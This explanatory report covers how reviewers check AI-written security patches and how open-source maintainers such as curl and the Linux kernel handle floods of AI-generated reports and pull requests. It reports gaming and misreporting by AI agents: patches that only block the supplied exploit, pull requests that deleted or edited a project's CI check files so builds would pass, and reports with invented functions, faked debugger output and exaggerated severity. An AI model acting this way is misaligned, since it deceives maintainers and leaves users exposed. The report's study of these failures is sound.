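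*FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) asks for a correction or retraction of FLAWED on different grounds. FLAWED states that very little earlier work exists in the area and cites only 19 sources, mostly company blog posts. It omits AutoPatchBench, a set of 136 repair tasks from Meta (2025), whose announcement discussed a Google system that had fixed 15 percent of the crashes it was given. Hussain also found arithmetic mistakes in FLAWED and objected that it called comments from three industry colleagues "peer review".

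The missing citations are a reason to trust the rest of the paper less, though they don't make any of the grades wrong. Hussain is a 1Password customer and used to work at Trail of Bits. She says all three of the paper's authors also used to work there, which would make this a dispute between former colleagues.

1Password later revised its post and updated the paper on October 26. Hoodlet is not an author of the updates. In the post, 1Password replies that it modeled plausible constraints on developers, including default settings, limits on cost and mistaken advice. It concedes that these may have held the agents back and suggests testing whether stronger verification would change the outcome. It also passes on advice from Anthropic, which makes one of the two models, that reviewers should verify patches by running them and leave the final decision to experts.

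The main percentages are unchanged in the revised post, but the framing is more careful. Ottenheimer had complained that the title left out the word "complex". The revised title refers to "complex, novel vulnerabilities", while the research page of 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* lists the study as "AI-generated vulnerability patches still require expert human review".

One revision, to the stated forecast, is harder to explain. In a September copy of the paper, Mierczuk and colleagues write that they had expected more than 30 percent of the patches to leave the flaw open or add a new one. In the revised post, they write that they had expected more than 67 percent to succeed. The change turns a result that was worse than a pessimistic forecast into a disappointment after an optimistic one.

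### Why 86 percent is only a ceiling

Trail of Bits also calculated its own figure from 1Password's data, using only the trials in which the agent could run code and had not been told to apply a wrong fix. In those trials, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86 percent) blocked the exploit that the researchers had supplied.

This figure measures the same thing as the first column of the PatchBench table, where agents stopped 83 percent of the original PoCs on average but solved 45 percent of the tasks. A complete fix has to block the supplied exploit, so the share of complete fixes in these trials can't be higher than 86 percent, and it could be much lower. 1Password chose flaws whose official fixes change code in several places, while an exploit usually takes only one path through the program. Agents that received the exploit also had instructions to stop once their patch blocked it, so they had no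 reason to look for other paths.

Trail of Bits itself says that blocking the exploit does not prove the repair is complete. Wheeler agrees and calls the figure far too generous as a measure of success. The figure does show that current agents can reliably pass the most obvious test of a patch when they can run that test.

### How often do people get it wrong?

None of these failure rates shows whether agents write worse patches than human developers. Ottenheimer made this objection to the FLAWED study, which had no human baseline. Ottenheimer also noted that the study's only two human fixes with a known outcome, in Linux and freenginx, were both defective. Two cases are too few to estimate a human failure rate, especially since both were noticed because something had gone wrong.

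Trail of Bits has a much larger record. After a security review, it checks whether its clients' patches resolve the flaws it reported. Among 2,265 flaws from 236 reviews between 2024 and 2026, the first fix failed to resolve the flaw in 283 cases, or 12.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval 10.5 to 14.5). These developers knew their software, had a detailed report and expected an expert to check the result. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because clients sometimes corrected mistakes after an informal conversation before the formal check.

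Trail of Bits' 12.5 percent is not directly comparable to the 41 percent of PatchBench tasks that Codex failed. Trail of Bits counted only fixes that did not fully resolve the reported flaw, while PatchBench also rejects patches that change the program's behavior. The 18 percent of tasks in which Codex failed to stop all the related crashing inputs is a closer match, but still a rough one, because PatchBench contains only flaws that are hard to locate and some of Trail of Bits' clients may have used AI to write their fixes. Trail of Bits acknowledges that a direct comparison would require people and agents to work on the same tasks under the same conditions.

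It reports figures from Patch the Planet, where engineers direct agents and check their work. By September 14, maintainers had decided on 186 pull requests and merged 126 of them. In 33 of the 126, the security fix itself changed during review. Maintainers explicitly rejected only four of the other 60 on technical grounds, and other work superseded most of the rest.

In October, Trail of Bits published a review of more than 130 merged patches by its engineers, with 21 confirmed regressions, meaning new defects in something that had worked before. That is roughly one patch in six, and none of the 21 broke a security protection. An earlier check found a typical example in go-jose, a library for encrypted messages. A patch stopped a crash caused by a missing header but exposed a gap in the library's checks, so go-jose accepted messages whose key length contradicted their declared encryption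 method. A later patch added the missing check. Trail of Bits does not count a patch that leaves part of the original flaw open as a regression, so the 21 cases do not show how many of the merged patches were cosmetic.

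## Which checks separate a code repair from a cosmetic change?

Checks on a security patch range from replaying one exploit, which takes seconds, to writing a mathematical proof, which can take years. Cosmetic changes easily pass the quickest checks, mainly because the person or AI agent who wrote the patch has usually run those checks already and edited the patch until it passed.

### Replaying the exploit

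The easiest check is to run the proof of concept before and after the patch. The run before the patch shows whether the test can detect the flaw. In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) record a third outcome, "inconclusive", for runs that time out or don't build, because a broken test setup can look like a successful repair. The reviewer should also use the original fuzzing driver, in case the patch changed it.

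Replaying the proof of concept (PoC) catches patches that don't work at all. *DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) created 496 faulty patches by adding small errors, such as a reversed condition, to developers' fixes. Replaying the PoC caught about half of them, because the program still crashed with 245. It catches far fewer of the wrong patches that AI agents write, because the agents can run the PoC themselves.

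Rounded figures from PatchBench show how little a pass then tells the reviewer. Suppose that an agent writes 100 patches, of which 50 are correct and 97 stop the PoC. All 50 correct patches stop it, so the other 47 that stop it are wrong. The chance that a patch is correct, given that it passed, is:

P(correct | pass) = P(correct) / P(pass) = 0.50 / 0.97 ≈ 0.52

The reviewer's estimate rises from 50 percent to about 52. If 80 of the 100 patches also stop variants of the PoC, the estimate for a patch that passes this harder check is 0.50 / 0.80, or about 63 percent.

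The formula is this simple because a correct patch is defined here as one that passes all of PatchBench's checks. That standard is slightly generous, because a few of the Codex patches that met it were still incomplete. But the 50 percent is rounded down from 57 to 59 percent for the three best agents. With the exact results for Codex, a patch that passes the PoC has a 61 percent chance of being correct, which rises to 72 percent if it passes the variants.

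### Attacking the patch with variants

Fuzzing is one way to generate variants. Shen and colleagues split their fuzzing time equally between two kinds of fuzzer. One followed the path of the original exploit, left it at different points, and found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw. The other explored the program more widely and found 4. A reviewer with little time should therefore start close to the known attack.

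The researchers kept only inputs that crashed the vulnerable program but did not crash it once their own reference fix was applied. A maintainer judging a new patch has no reference fix, so if an input still crashes the patched program, someone has to find out whether a different bug is the cause.

Fuzzers also depend on a visible failure, usually a crash, and many flaws don't cause one. plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives, had such a flaw. An archive entry named ../escape.txt made it write a file outside the target folder. In 2016, its developers added a check that the full path of each file starts with the full path of the target folder. That stopped the reported attack, but the check ignored where the folder's name ended, so if the target was /tmp/x/target, a file in /tmp/x/target_EVIL passed. The developers closed this gap in 2025 by requiring a path separator after the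 folder's name.

Iranmanesh and colleagues built P2Patch to find such gaps. One AI agent writes a working exploit for the reported flaw, and a second agent changes the program until the exploit fails. The first agent then attacks each patched version with a different exploit of the same weakness. If the new exploit works, the second agent has to block it as well as the earlier ones.

The researchers tried this on 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java projects. In 41 percent of runs, the attacking agent found a new exploit after the patch had blocked the first one. They then tested the final patches against a separate set of attacks that the developers' official fixes block. P2Patch's patches blocked 84.7 percent of them, compared with 78.1 percent for patches that Claude Code wrote in a single pass. About 15 percent of the attacks still worked against P2Patch's patches, so a failed search for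 an exploit doesn't prove that none exists.

### DeepDiff and harmless inputs

A patch can stop a flaw by breaking the program, and more attacks won't expose this. A reviewer can check for it by running inputs that never triggered the flaw and comparing the program's behavior before and after the patch. PatchBench compares patches with a reference fix, and without that comparison, agents would have appeared to solve 8.1 percentage points more tasks on average. DeepDiff, which Sarker and Lahiri presented in October 2026, needs no reference fix because it compares the patched program with the vulnerable one.

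A vulnerable program usually handles ordinary inputs correctly, so a repair should preserve that behavior. OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, had a function that converted a name to a number and used the number as a position in a table without checking that the table was long enough. One faulty patch got a condition backward and rejected every valid name. The proof-of-concept input no longer crashed the program, and the project's tests passed because none of them covered this behavior. But when given a valid name, the original program creates a file and the patched one doesn't.

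DeepDiff first has a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both versions of the code and propose inputs on which they should behave differently. A model then turns each proposal into an actual input, and DeepDiff discards any that crash the old program. It runs both versions on the remaining inputs and compares the values that the affected function writes. If the values differ, the reviewer gets a specific input to examine.

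Sarker and Lahiri tested several versions of the method on the 251 faulty patches that had stopped the PoC and on 134 good patches:

| Method | Faulty patches caught (%) | Good patches flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compare both versions on altered copies of the PoC | 10 | 6 |
| Compare both versions on inputs that the model proposed for the patch | 64 | 18 |
| The same, but the model must also give evidence of a visible change | 62 | 13 |
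| Use the model's proposals alone, without running the program | 79 | 19 |

Running harmless inputs without comparing the results caught only 6 percent of the faulty patches. If half of all patches are correct, a patch that passes the second method in the table has about a 69 percent chance of being correct. The model did better alone, but its proposals still need testing. When the researchers ran 2,898 usable inputs built from them, the two versions differed on 65 percent. A maintainer can replay an input that shows a difference, which makes it better evidence than the model's unverified output.

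These rates may not hold for patches that agents write. The errors were artificial, and the researchers chose only flaws that developers had fixed with a small change inside the vulnerable function. DeepDiff checks for broken behavior but does not test whether other attacks still work, so it can't replace the variants.

Some false alarms are unavoidable because developers sometimes deliberately change how a program handles inputs that did not crash it. Only 29 percent of the false alarms came from weaknesses in the comparison method itself. For mruby, comparing patches with the old program could even favor the wrong one. If an input made the old program silently use wrong arguments, the agent's guard would pass the comparison because it preserves that behavior, while the developers' repair would raise an alarm because it corrects the behavior.

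### Unit tests

Unit tests are short programs in which developers record what a piece of code should do. They take little effort to run but a lot to write, because the author has to know the intended behavior. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) shows how much they can matter. Its system submitted 42 patches in DARPA's contest, all of which had passed the available checks. Of the 28 patches for flaws that the organizers had planted, which came with functional tests, 1 was wrong, compared with 10 of the 14 patches for other flaws, which lacked such tests. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the gap is very large. One of the wrong patches caught the error caused by malformed JSON data and returned nothing, which hid the failure without fixing the parsing mistake.

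A project's existing tests rarely cover the flaw, since a test that did would probably have exposed it. Gatti Pinheiro (2026), in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, describes an example from CVE-Bench, an evaluation of five AI models on 20 flaws in Python projects. JupyterHub, a server for shared programming notebooks, exempted too many requests from its protection against forged requests. GPT-5.4 mini removed one exemption but left the one that attackers could use, and the patch passed every existing test. Tests can also miss changes in behavior. In PatchBench, Codex failed the unit tests in about 10 percent of tasks but failed the comparison of outputs in about 20 percent.

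Developers often add new tests with a repair. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 209 flaws with such tests and tried three AI repair systems on them. Of the patches that passed the PoC and the older tests, more than 40 percent failed the new ones. The older tests evidently miss a lot, but the new tests sometimes require the developers' own repair strategy or coding conventions, so some of the failed patches may have been sound.

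### The same mistake elsewhere, and its cause

Programmers often repeat a mistake in similar pieces of code. The network proxy shadowsocks-libev could read past the end of its input when parsing the word "true", because it checked for one character too few. The code for "false" and "null" had the same mistake. The PoC triggered only the first mistake, but the patch from Kim and colleagues' system corrected all three.

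A reviewer can look for such copies by searching for the expression that the patch changed or by rerunning a static analyzer, a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code without executing it. *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Hu et al., 2025) lists several repair tools that rescan the patched program this way. A text search misses copies that are written differently, and an analyzer finds only what its rules describe. Other projects may be worth searching too, since Iranmanesh and colleagues found the faulty path check from plexus-utils in other projects' official fixes.

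A written account of the root cause takes everyone more time. It should show where the bad data first arise, how they reach the point of failure and why the change stops them. For mruby, the agent would have had to explain why the first register held a number when the virtual machine expected an array. Saying that it had added a check before the read would not explain this.

The explanation of a patch needs to be specific enough to check. Sarker and Lahiri noticed that their model invented far more problems when they did not require it to list the file, line and branch at each step. A language model can fluently explain a patch that doesn't work, so the reviewer should test what the explanation implies.

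A correct account of a flaw doesn't guarantee a correct patch. In one CVE-Bench run, GPT-5.5 identified that python-multipart, a library that reads web forms, needed limits on the number and size of headers. On its last permitted step, it added three suitably named settings but no code to enforce them. In 2016, the plexus-utils developers also understood their flaw but got the comparison wrong.

### Expert review

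An expert can consider the code, test results and explanation together, and can reject a patch that passed every automatic check. The contest organizers rejected 11 of the 42 patches from Kim and colleagues' system this way. Shen and colleagues read the Codex patches that had passed every PatchBench check and found that some were incomplete. The incomplete patches changed more of the program's state than necessary, in ways that no test input exercised.

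Experts also miss defects. In *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Li, Shezan and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that about 12 percent of security patches are defective, with 7 percent not completely fixing the flaw and 5 percent introducing a new one. Presumably someone had reviewed many of these patches. Because expert time is scarce, it makes sense to run the automatic checks first and give the reviewer any input on which the old and new versions differ.

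### When a checker rejects a good fix

A checker can also reject a patch that works. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Well Begun is Half Done*, tested their repair system, LoopRepair, on 40 flaws, and it produced 27 plausible patches. Two volunteers independently judged whether each patch was equivalent in meaning to the developers' fix, which it had to be to count as correct, and a third settled disagreements. They accepted 15 of the 27.

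One rejected patch, for CVE-2017-7600, checked for a missing pointer but not for a value above the largest number that 32 bits can hold. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the patch stopped the known exploit, but they rejected it because it was not equivalent to the developers' version. They were probably right to reject it, since an input with a larger value could still cause trouble. But differing from the official fix was a poor reason, and a test with an oversized value would have given a better one. Some of the other rejected patches may have been valid alternatives, so the count of 15 correct patches is closer to a minimum than an exact figure.

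Requiring a patch to be equivalent to the official fix is too strict, partly because many flaws have more than one good repair. The official fix may also be incomplete, as it was in plexus-utils. Iranmanesh and colleagues collected attacks that still worked after the official fixes. Claude Code's single-pass patches blocked 42.1 percent of these attacks, and P2Patch's blocked 62.5 percent. A judge who required equivalence would have to mark a patch wrong for blocking attacks that the official fix missed.

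Automatic tests can have the same bias. For CVE-Bench, Gatti Pinheiro had Claude Sonnet write security tests from each flaw's public description, the old code and the official fix. Each test had to fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, but a test that does both may still reject other valid repairs. In a revision dated May 28, 2026, Gatti Pinheiro reported that five of the tests had done so. Correcting them raised each model's solve rate by 3 to 7 points. The ranking stayed the same, but differences between OpenAI's and Poolside's models became statistically significant.

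*PatchEval* (2025), a larger set of repair tasks, made a similar correction in July 2026. Some of its tests, adapted from the projects' own test suites, had required a particular way of fixing the flaw. Shen and colleagues raise a related concern about Meta's AutoPatchBench, which compares the internal state of individual functions. Two programs can produce the same results through different internal steps, so this comparison may reject good patches.

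A better check tests for the security property and the intended results. PatchBench's security check, for example, accepts a patch whether the program rejects the malicious input or processes it safely. Sarker and Lahiri consider a wrongly accepted patch more serious than a false alarm, because the bad patch may reach users, whereas a developer can examine and dismiss the alarm. That is reasonable if someone has time to examine the alarms. Otherwise, a good patch may wait while the flaw stays open.

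### What a formal proof guarantees

A formal proof can cover every input within stated limits, while tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. Some repair tools use a limited form of proof. Hu and colleagues describe ExtractFix, which expresses the security requirement as a logical condition, such as requiring an index to stay below the length of an array. It then checks the patched code against that condition using a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together.

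Proofs about whole programs have traditionally taken too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. But if a computer can check every step of a finished proof, the reviewer doesn't have to trust the reasoning of the person or model that wrote it. The reviewer still has to read exactly what the proof shows.

A proof can show that a single-threaded test program built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, whereas fuzzing tests only a sample of those inputs. If a patch blocked the PoC but left a variant that still caused such a crash, the claim would be false, so no valid proof of it could exist.

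This proof wouldn't cover longer inputs, programs with several threads, or parts of the library that the test program never calls. It also wouldn't cover flaws that cause no memory error, such as the one in plexus-utils. Proofs of other properties could cover those flaws, but someone would first have to state the properties precisely.

A proof about memory errors doesn't show that the program still does its job. The faulty OpenSC patch would pass a proof check for the flaw it addressed, because a function that rejects every valid name never reaches the dangerous write. The agent's mruby patch would fail if the test program included assignments to arrays, which still read memory out of bounds. But if the agent had copied its guard into every routine that reads arguments, the proof might have succeeded even though mruby would still have computed some answers from the wrong arguments.

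## How do open-source maintainers recognize an empty submission?

Fuzzing a patch or comparing it with the old program takes time, so maintainers first decide whether a submission deserves that effort. An empty submission reports a flaw that doesn't exist, or changes code without repairing or improving anything. People sent these before chatbots, but writing a convincing one used to take knowledge and effort.

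The best-documented case is curl, the tool that Cisco's firmware blocked by name. Other programs also use it as a library, and its founder and lead developer puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). A real flaw in curl could affect many people, so its maintainers feel obliged to read every report.

### A flaw in a function that did not exist

In May 2025, someone reported a "novel exploit" in how curl handles HTTP/3, the latest version of the web's main protocol. The report included a proof of concept, a description of the test setup and output from the debugger GDB. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, recounts what Stenberg said about the report at a conference the following February. The function named in the report did not exist in curl, and the GDB session was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time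 on the report because it looked credible.

Searching curl's source code for the function's name would have exposed the problem in seconds. Fake debugger output is harder to spot, because a maintainer has to rerun the test to know whether the output is real. Screenshots are also hard to verify. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes an open-source mentor who received AI-generated screenshots of a user interface that did not exist.

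curl had run a bug bounty, a program that pays for reports of real flaws, since April 2019. The program led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. For years, over 15 percent of the reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5 percent, as Stenberg wrote when he announced the program's end. In his talk, he described this as a fall from one in six to one in 20 or 30. At one in six, the team reads five other reports for each real vulnerability. At one in 25, it reads 24.

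Before the bounty ended, Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public ridicule worked a little better, though not well enough. The bounty ended on January 31, 2026, mainly because of AI slop. Stenberg also complained that other reports had become worse, and that many reporters argued fiercely for the severity of their findings but rarely helped write a fix.

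### What submitters gain

curl's bounty paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, which in Stenberg's view is why every report called its flaw critical. A chatbot can write a report in minutes, so even a one-in-a-hundred chance of the smallest reward, worth $5 on average, may be enough to tempt someone.

But money can't be the whole explanation. HackerOne, which hosted curl's bounty program, compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Over four quarters, curl's reports rose sharply while the others' stayed flat or fell slightly. An audience member at Stenberg's talk said their project's security reports had increased by 600 percent even though it had never paid a bounty.

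Ending curl's bounty didn't settle the question either. Reports became less frequent at first, but curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub on the day the bounty ended, so the drop may have had nothing to do with money. Slop had already reached the new inbox by the time of Stenberg's weekly email of February 12, 2026. By May, with no bounty on offer, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025.

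Some of these reporters probably wanted credit for a CVE, which a security researcher can show to employers and clients. The equivalent for pull requests is the record of public activity that GitHub displays on a user's profile page. Afroz and colleagues collected developers' complaints from blogs, Reddit and a mailing list for open-source mentors. Several said that people "farm GitHub contributions for resumes" because of the difficult job market. One suspected that some users were building realistic profiles to prepare for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other programs depend on.

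Maintainers are guessing at submitters' motives. Some submitters may just be curious about what their AI agents can do, or may want to help but not know how.

### Why polish stopped being a useful sign

In March 2026, curl returned to HackerOne without offering a bounty, and the fake reports almost disappeared. The following month, Stenberg reported that 15 to 16 percent of submissions were real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the surge in fake reports, and that nearly all submissions showed signs of AI. That autumn, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that curl had received hundreds of reports in the last few months, all of them involving AI. He no longer calls them slop because they are usually accurate, though much too long.

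Better AI tools probably explain more of this change than curl's new rules do. When Stenberg asked other maintainers, people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, described the same trend. Those projects are unlikely to have all just closed a bounty. Patches seem to have improved too. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, says the early AI fixes he found in other people's copies of his project, a terminal emulator library, only covered up symptoms. Over the past year, the fixes have mostly been "in the right ballpark". He estimates that AI now plays some part in 80 percent of the pull requests he receives.

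In his February talk, Stenberg listed the marks of an AI-written report: an apology for finding a problem, perfect English, a title capitalized like a book's, and too many bullet points and words. Most of these marks still show that someone used AI, but when every report has them, they don't help a maintainer tell real flaws from false ones.

A few years ago, a long, careful report suggested that its author had spent days on the problem. In 2025, the same care was a reason for suspicion, and now it is weak evidence either way. Some polished reports are important. In the autumn of 2026, curl brought a release forward to fix a flaw it rated as high severity, a rating it had given only two other flaws since 2021 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). A maintainer who deleted everything that read like AI would probably have deleted that report.

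The usual fault in the reports curl receives is now exaggeration. In May, a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which curl's security team accepted one, at low severity. In November, an Anthropic scanning service sent 45 more reports. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five as low-severity vulnerabilities and classified 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last described correct code as vulnerable and recommended a replacement that would have introduced that vulnerability. curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains why it accepted so few.

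Many of the newer findings depend on combinations of settings that no real program is likely to use. Stenberg doubts that giving these problems CVE numbers and advisories protects anyone. A fix for such a problem can be correct and still come close to security theater, because users read about a repaired vulnerability that never put them in danger. However, curl can't dismiss every minor report, because a reporter can appeal and another organization may then assign the CVE number.

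### 1,786 pull requests marked as slop

When Stenberg closed the bounty, other projects had already had the same trouble with pull requests, though curl had not yet. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular and mature projects on GitHub for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. They looked for labels containing terms such as "slop" or "ai-spam", and for similar words in titles, because maintainers often rename a pull request they consider worthless. After removing 173 false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects. The earliest dated from July 2024, and the monthly number peaked at 342 in May 2026.

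The total is a minimum, since the search missed every maintainer who closed a bad pull request without using one of those words. Hugging Face's transformers, a library for running AI models, and click, a Python library for command-line programs, together account for 42 percent of the pull requests.

Maintainers merged only 11, or 0.6 percent, of the 1,786 pull requests labeled as slop. An older study of ordinary pull requests, from before AI coding tools, found that 85 percent were merged. A low merge rate is expected here, because few maintainers would label something as slop and then accept it, so the speed of rejection is more informative. Half of the rejected pull requests were closed within about six and a half hours. Their size didn't distinguish them from ordinary pull requests, since the typical one in each study changed two files in a single commit.

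Only 13.9 percent of the authors disclosed at the start that they had used AI, and another 1.6 percent did so after a maintainer asked. Some of the others may not have used AI, because the label records a maintainer's opinion, and some of the 4 percent who protested said they had not used it.

Raskin and colleagues also read the discussions to find out why maintainers had flagged or closed each pull request. The table lists the most common reasons human maintainers gave. A pull request can appear in more than one row.

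| Reason | Pull requests | What the reason concerns |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | – |
| Breaks the project's AI policy | 141 | Project rules |
| Makes no sense to the maintainer | 122 | The change |
| Looks AI-generated, with no further reason | 117 | Style |
| Has no value for the project | 92 | The change |
| Breaks other contribution rules | 88 | Project rules |
| Author's profile | 82 | The sender |
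| Duplicates an open pull request | 76 | The change |
| Lacks evidence of testing | 67 | The change |
| Does not fix the problem | 64 | The change |
| Is inconsistent with itself or with its description | 49 | The change |
| Fixes a fault that never occurs, or adds a feature nobody discussed | 46 | The change |
| Does not build | 42 | The change |

According to the study's abstract, most of the pull requests received no reason, but the table counts only 439 of these, about a quarter of the total, and 339 of them came from transformers and click. Maintainers may have been too tired to explain, or may have decided that replying would only encourage more submissions. The stated reasons are not entirely reliable, since a maintainer who closed a pull request on instinct might later cite a failed build because it sounds fairer.

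### Signs that anyone can check

Maintainers can check for a missing function, a failed build, a duplicate, or a proof of concept that doesn't run. These checks have an advantage over intuition because a second person can repeat them and should get the same answer, and an honest author can fix the mistake and resubmit. Most are quick, and software can do some of them before a maintainer looks at the submission.

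The sender of a patch can still tamper with automatic checks. In Uptime Kuma, a website monitoring tool, one pull request deleted the configuration of the project's checks so that the build would pass. Another, in the transformers library, edited the file that controls that project's checks. Raskin and colleagues think the submitters may have lost control of their AI agents. Reviewers should therefore look at any changes to tests and build files before trusting a passing result.

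Another pull request to transformers is the study's closest example of unrequested hardening of AI software. Its author relied on a false alarm from a static analyzer and "fixed" a problem that could not occur in practice. Merging it would have added a repair to the project's history without improving the software for its users.

No test can show that a patch works if there was no failure to stop. The simplest defense is to ask the author for an input that makes the unpatched program fail. An author who can't supply one may still be right, because some real weaknesses are hard to trigger, but the change is unproven and the maintainer has no urgent reason to merge it.

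These quick checks expose empty submissions well but often miss cosmetic patches. The AI agent's guard in mruby would have passed them all, because it concerned a real function and a real crash, the program built, and the proof of concept stopped working. Only 64 of the flagged pull requests were marked as failing to fix the problem, but other fixes may have failed too, since maintainers who close a pull request within hours have rarely tested whether the fix works.

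### More submissions than reviewers can read

Maintainers estimate that they receive much more slop than the number of labels would suggest. In a survey published in October 2026, they estimated that slop made up 25 percent of incoming pull requests, and 31 percent in large projects (Linux Foundation, *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*). Fifty-nine percent of maintainers said that contributions had increased since generative AI became common, as did 69 percent in large projects.

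Large projects (more than 50 contributors) have more reviewers but don't seem to cope better. Carter, who heads the foundation's research, reports in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* that 64 percent of their maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. Burnout has replaced code quality as their main worry. Carter writes that more submissions now look clean at first glance but lack proper testing or don't fit the rest of the program.

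The survey had only 234 respondents, and the 25 percent figure is their impression rather than a count. That figure doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that only 76 of 10,000 projects had labeled slop, because most maintainers may never use a label. But the true share could be well below 25 percent if people remember the worst submissions best.

Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports from the same survey that about a quarter of the maintainers had no way of checking AI-assisted code. Others read the code themselves or trusted contributors they already knew. Three in four used AI tools to help, usually to summarize a change or look for errors in its logic. Among contributors, six in ten said they read AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it, though about one in five never mention that they used AI.

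Getting rid of slop does not solve maintainers' shortage of time. curl's maintainers were under more pressure after the fake reports stopped, because each real flaw needs a fix, an advisory and an investigation of when it first appeared. They refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 to rest. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

### What judging the sender costs newcomers

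A maintainer with no time to test a change can still check who sent it. A program that screens pull requests to the transformers library flags those from new GitHub accounts and from accounts that have forked an unusual number of projects within 24 hours. Forking that many projects is fairly specific to mass submission, but a new account could also belong to a student making a first contribution.

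Judging submissions by style is just as unfair. People who write English as a second language have good reason to let an AI tool correct their writing, and the result has the polish that Stenberg joked about. De Icaza, a veteran programmer from Mexico, discloses that he used an AI tool on his post complaining about careless AI contributors.

Good first pull requests now arrive among many bad ones, and one-time contributors already have a harder time getting code accepted. Afroz and colleagues studied 294 widely used projects and found that the merge rate for these contributors' pull requests in 2025 was 18 percent lower than they had projected from earlier trends. The drop could come from worse submissions or warier reviewers, and the data can't separate the two.

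This harms projects later, because future maintainers come from today's newcomers. Lamb (2026), who helps run the database query engine Apache DataFusion, writes in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* that he used to review new contributors' work first because teaching them was an investment in the community. Now some people send more than ten pull requests in a day, and his comments often get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes. He has decided to focus on people who use the software.

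Lamb's test is still about the sender, but it is better than account age because someone who uses the software can usually explain what went wrong and why it matters. A newcomer can pass it with a first pull request. Maintainers can more safely use any sign about the sender to decide which submissions to read first than to decide which to reject. An established account doesn't guarantee good code, especially if people are building up profiles to gain trust.

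## Do disclosure tags and submission rules help reviewers?

A project can require submitters to name the tool that wrote a patch, take responsibility for it, or show that it works, instead of guessing from their profile or style. Most rules about AI cover authorship and responsibility. Few require evidence that the patch works, which is what a reviewer who suspects a cosmetic patch mainly needs.

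### The Linux kernel's AI policy

In April 2026, after months of debate, the Linux kernel project formally allowed AI-assisted code on the condition that contributors disclose it, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code*. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* gives this example of the line that contributors should add to a patch:

`Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`

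The disclosure line names the AI tool, the model version, and any specialized analysis programs, such as Coccinelle and sparse, which search C code for patterns and mistakes. Contributors don't list ordinary tools such as editors and compilers.

Kernel patches also carry a Signed-off-by line, which is older than the AI policy. The person who adds it certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's license. AI agents must not add this line, because only a human can legally certify the statement. The human who submits an AI-assisted patch must review all the generated code, make sure it complies with the license, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution.

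The AI policy adds no requirement to show that a patch works. Under it, the AI agent's guard in mruby would have needed an Assisted-by line and a person's sign-off. A reviewer would have known which model wrote the guard and whom to ask about it, but not that the mistake was still in the compiler.

### What the tag was for

*submitting-patches: (AI?) Tool disclosure tag* (Gilbert, 2025) proposed an earlier version of the tag for any patch that a tool had largely written. Developers could then find everything in the kernel that came from a tool if it turned out to be bad at one type of check or if someone raised a copyright claim. Gilbert also hoped that having to acknowledge AI might make people more careful with its output.

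Steven Rostedt, a kernel maintainer, gave the best example of how a tag could help a reviewer. Rostedt accepted a patch without knowing that AI wrote it, and learned this later from a news article. Knowing this during the review, Rostedt would have read the patch more thoroughly and found a very minor mistake. This is one case, judged in hindsight, but it is a plausible account of how a label changes a review.

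Other developers doubted that a label would be informative enough. Konstantin Ryabitsev pointed out that the name of a tool doesn't show how someone used it, and preferred a description in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. It was also unclear which tools would need a label. Sasha Levin asked about Clippy, a checker for the Rust language that suggests corrections and can apply them automatically. Rostedt proposed crediting an AI tool whenever the contributor would have credited a human for the same help.

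Torvalds objected that careless submitters will not disclose their use of AI. If so, the tag mostly marks patches from conscientious people, and a reviewer who relies on it may spend extra time on the wrong ones. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) quotes another developer, Mark Brown, who also expected people to use AI without saying so but argued that the project should therefore encourage them to be open about it.

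Experience elsewhere supports Torvalds's prediction. People who sent reports to curl soon stopped admitting that they used AI, and only about 14 percent of contributors whose pull requests were marked as slop disclosed AI use at the start.

### How the debate ended

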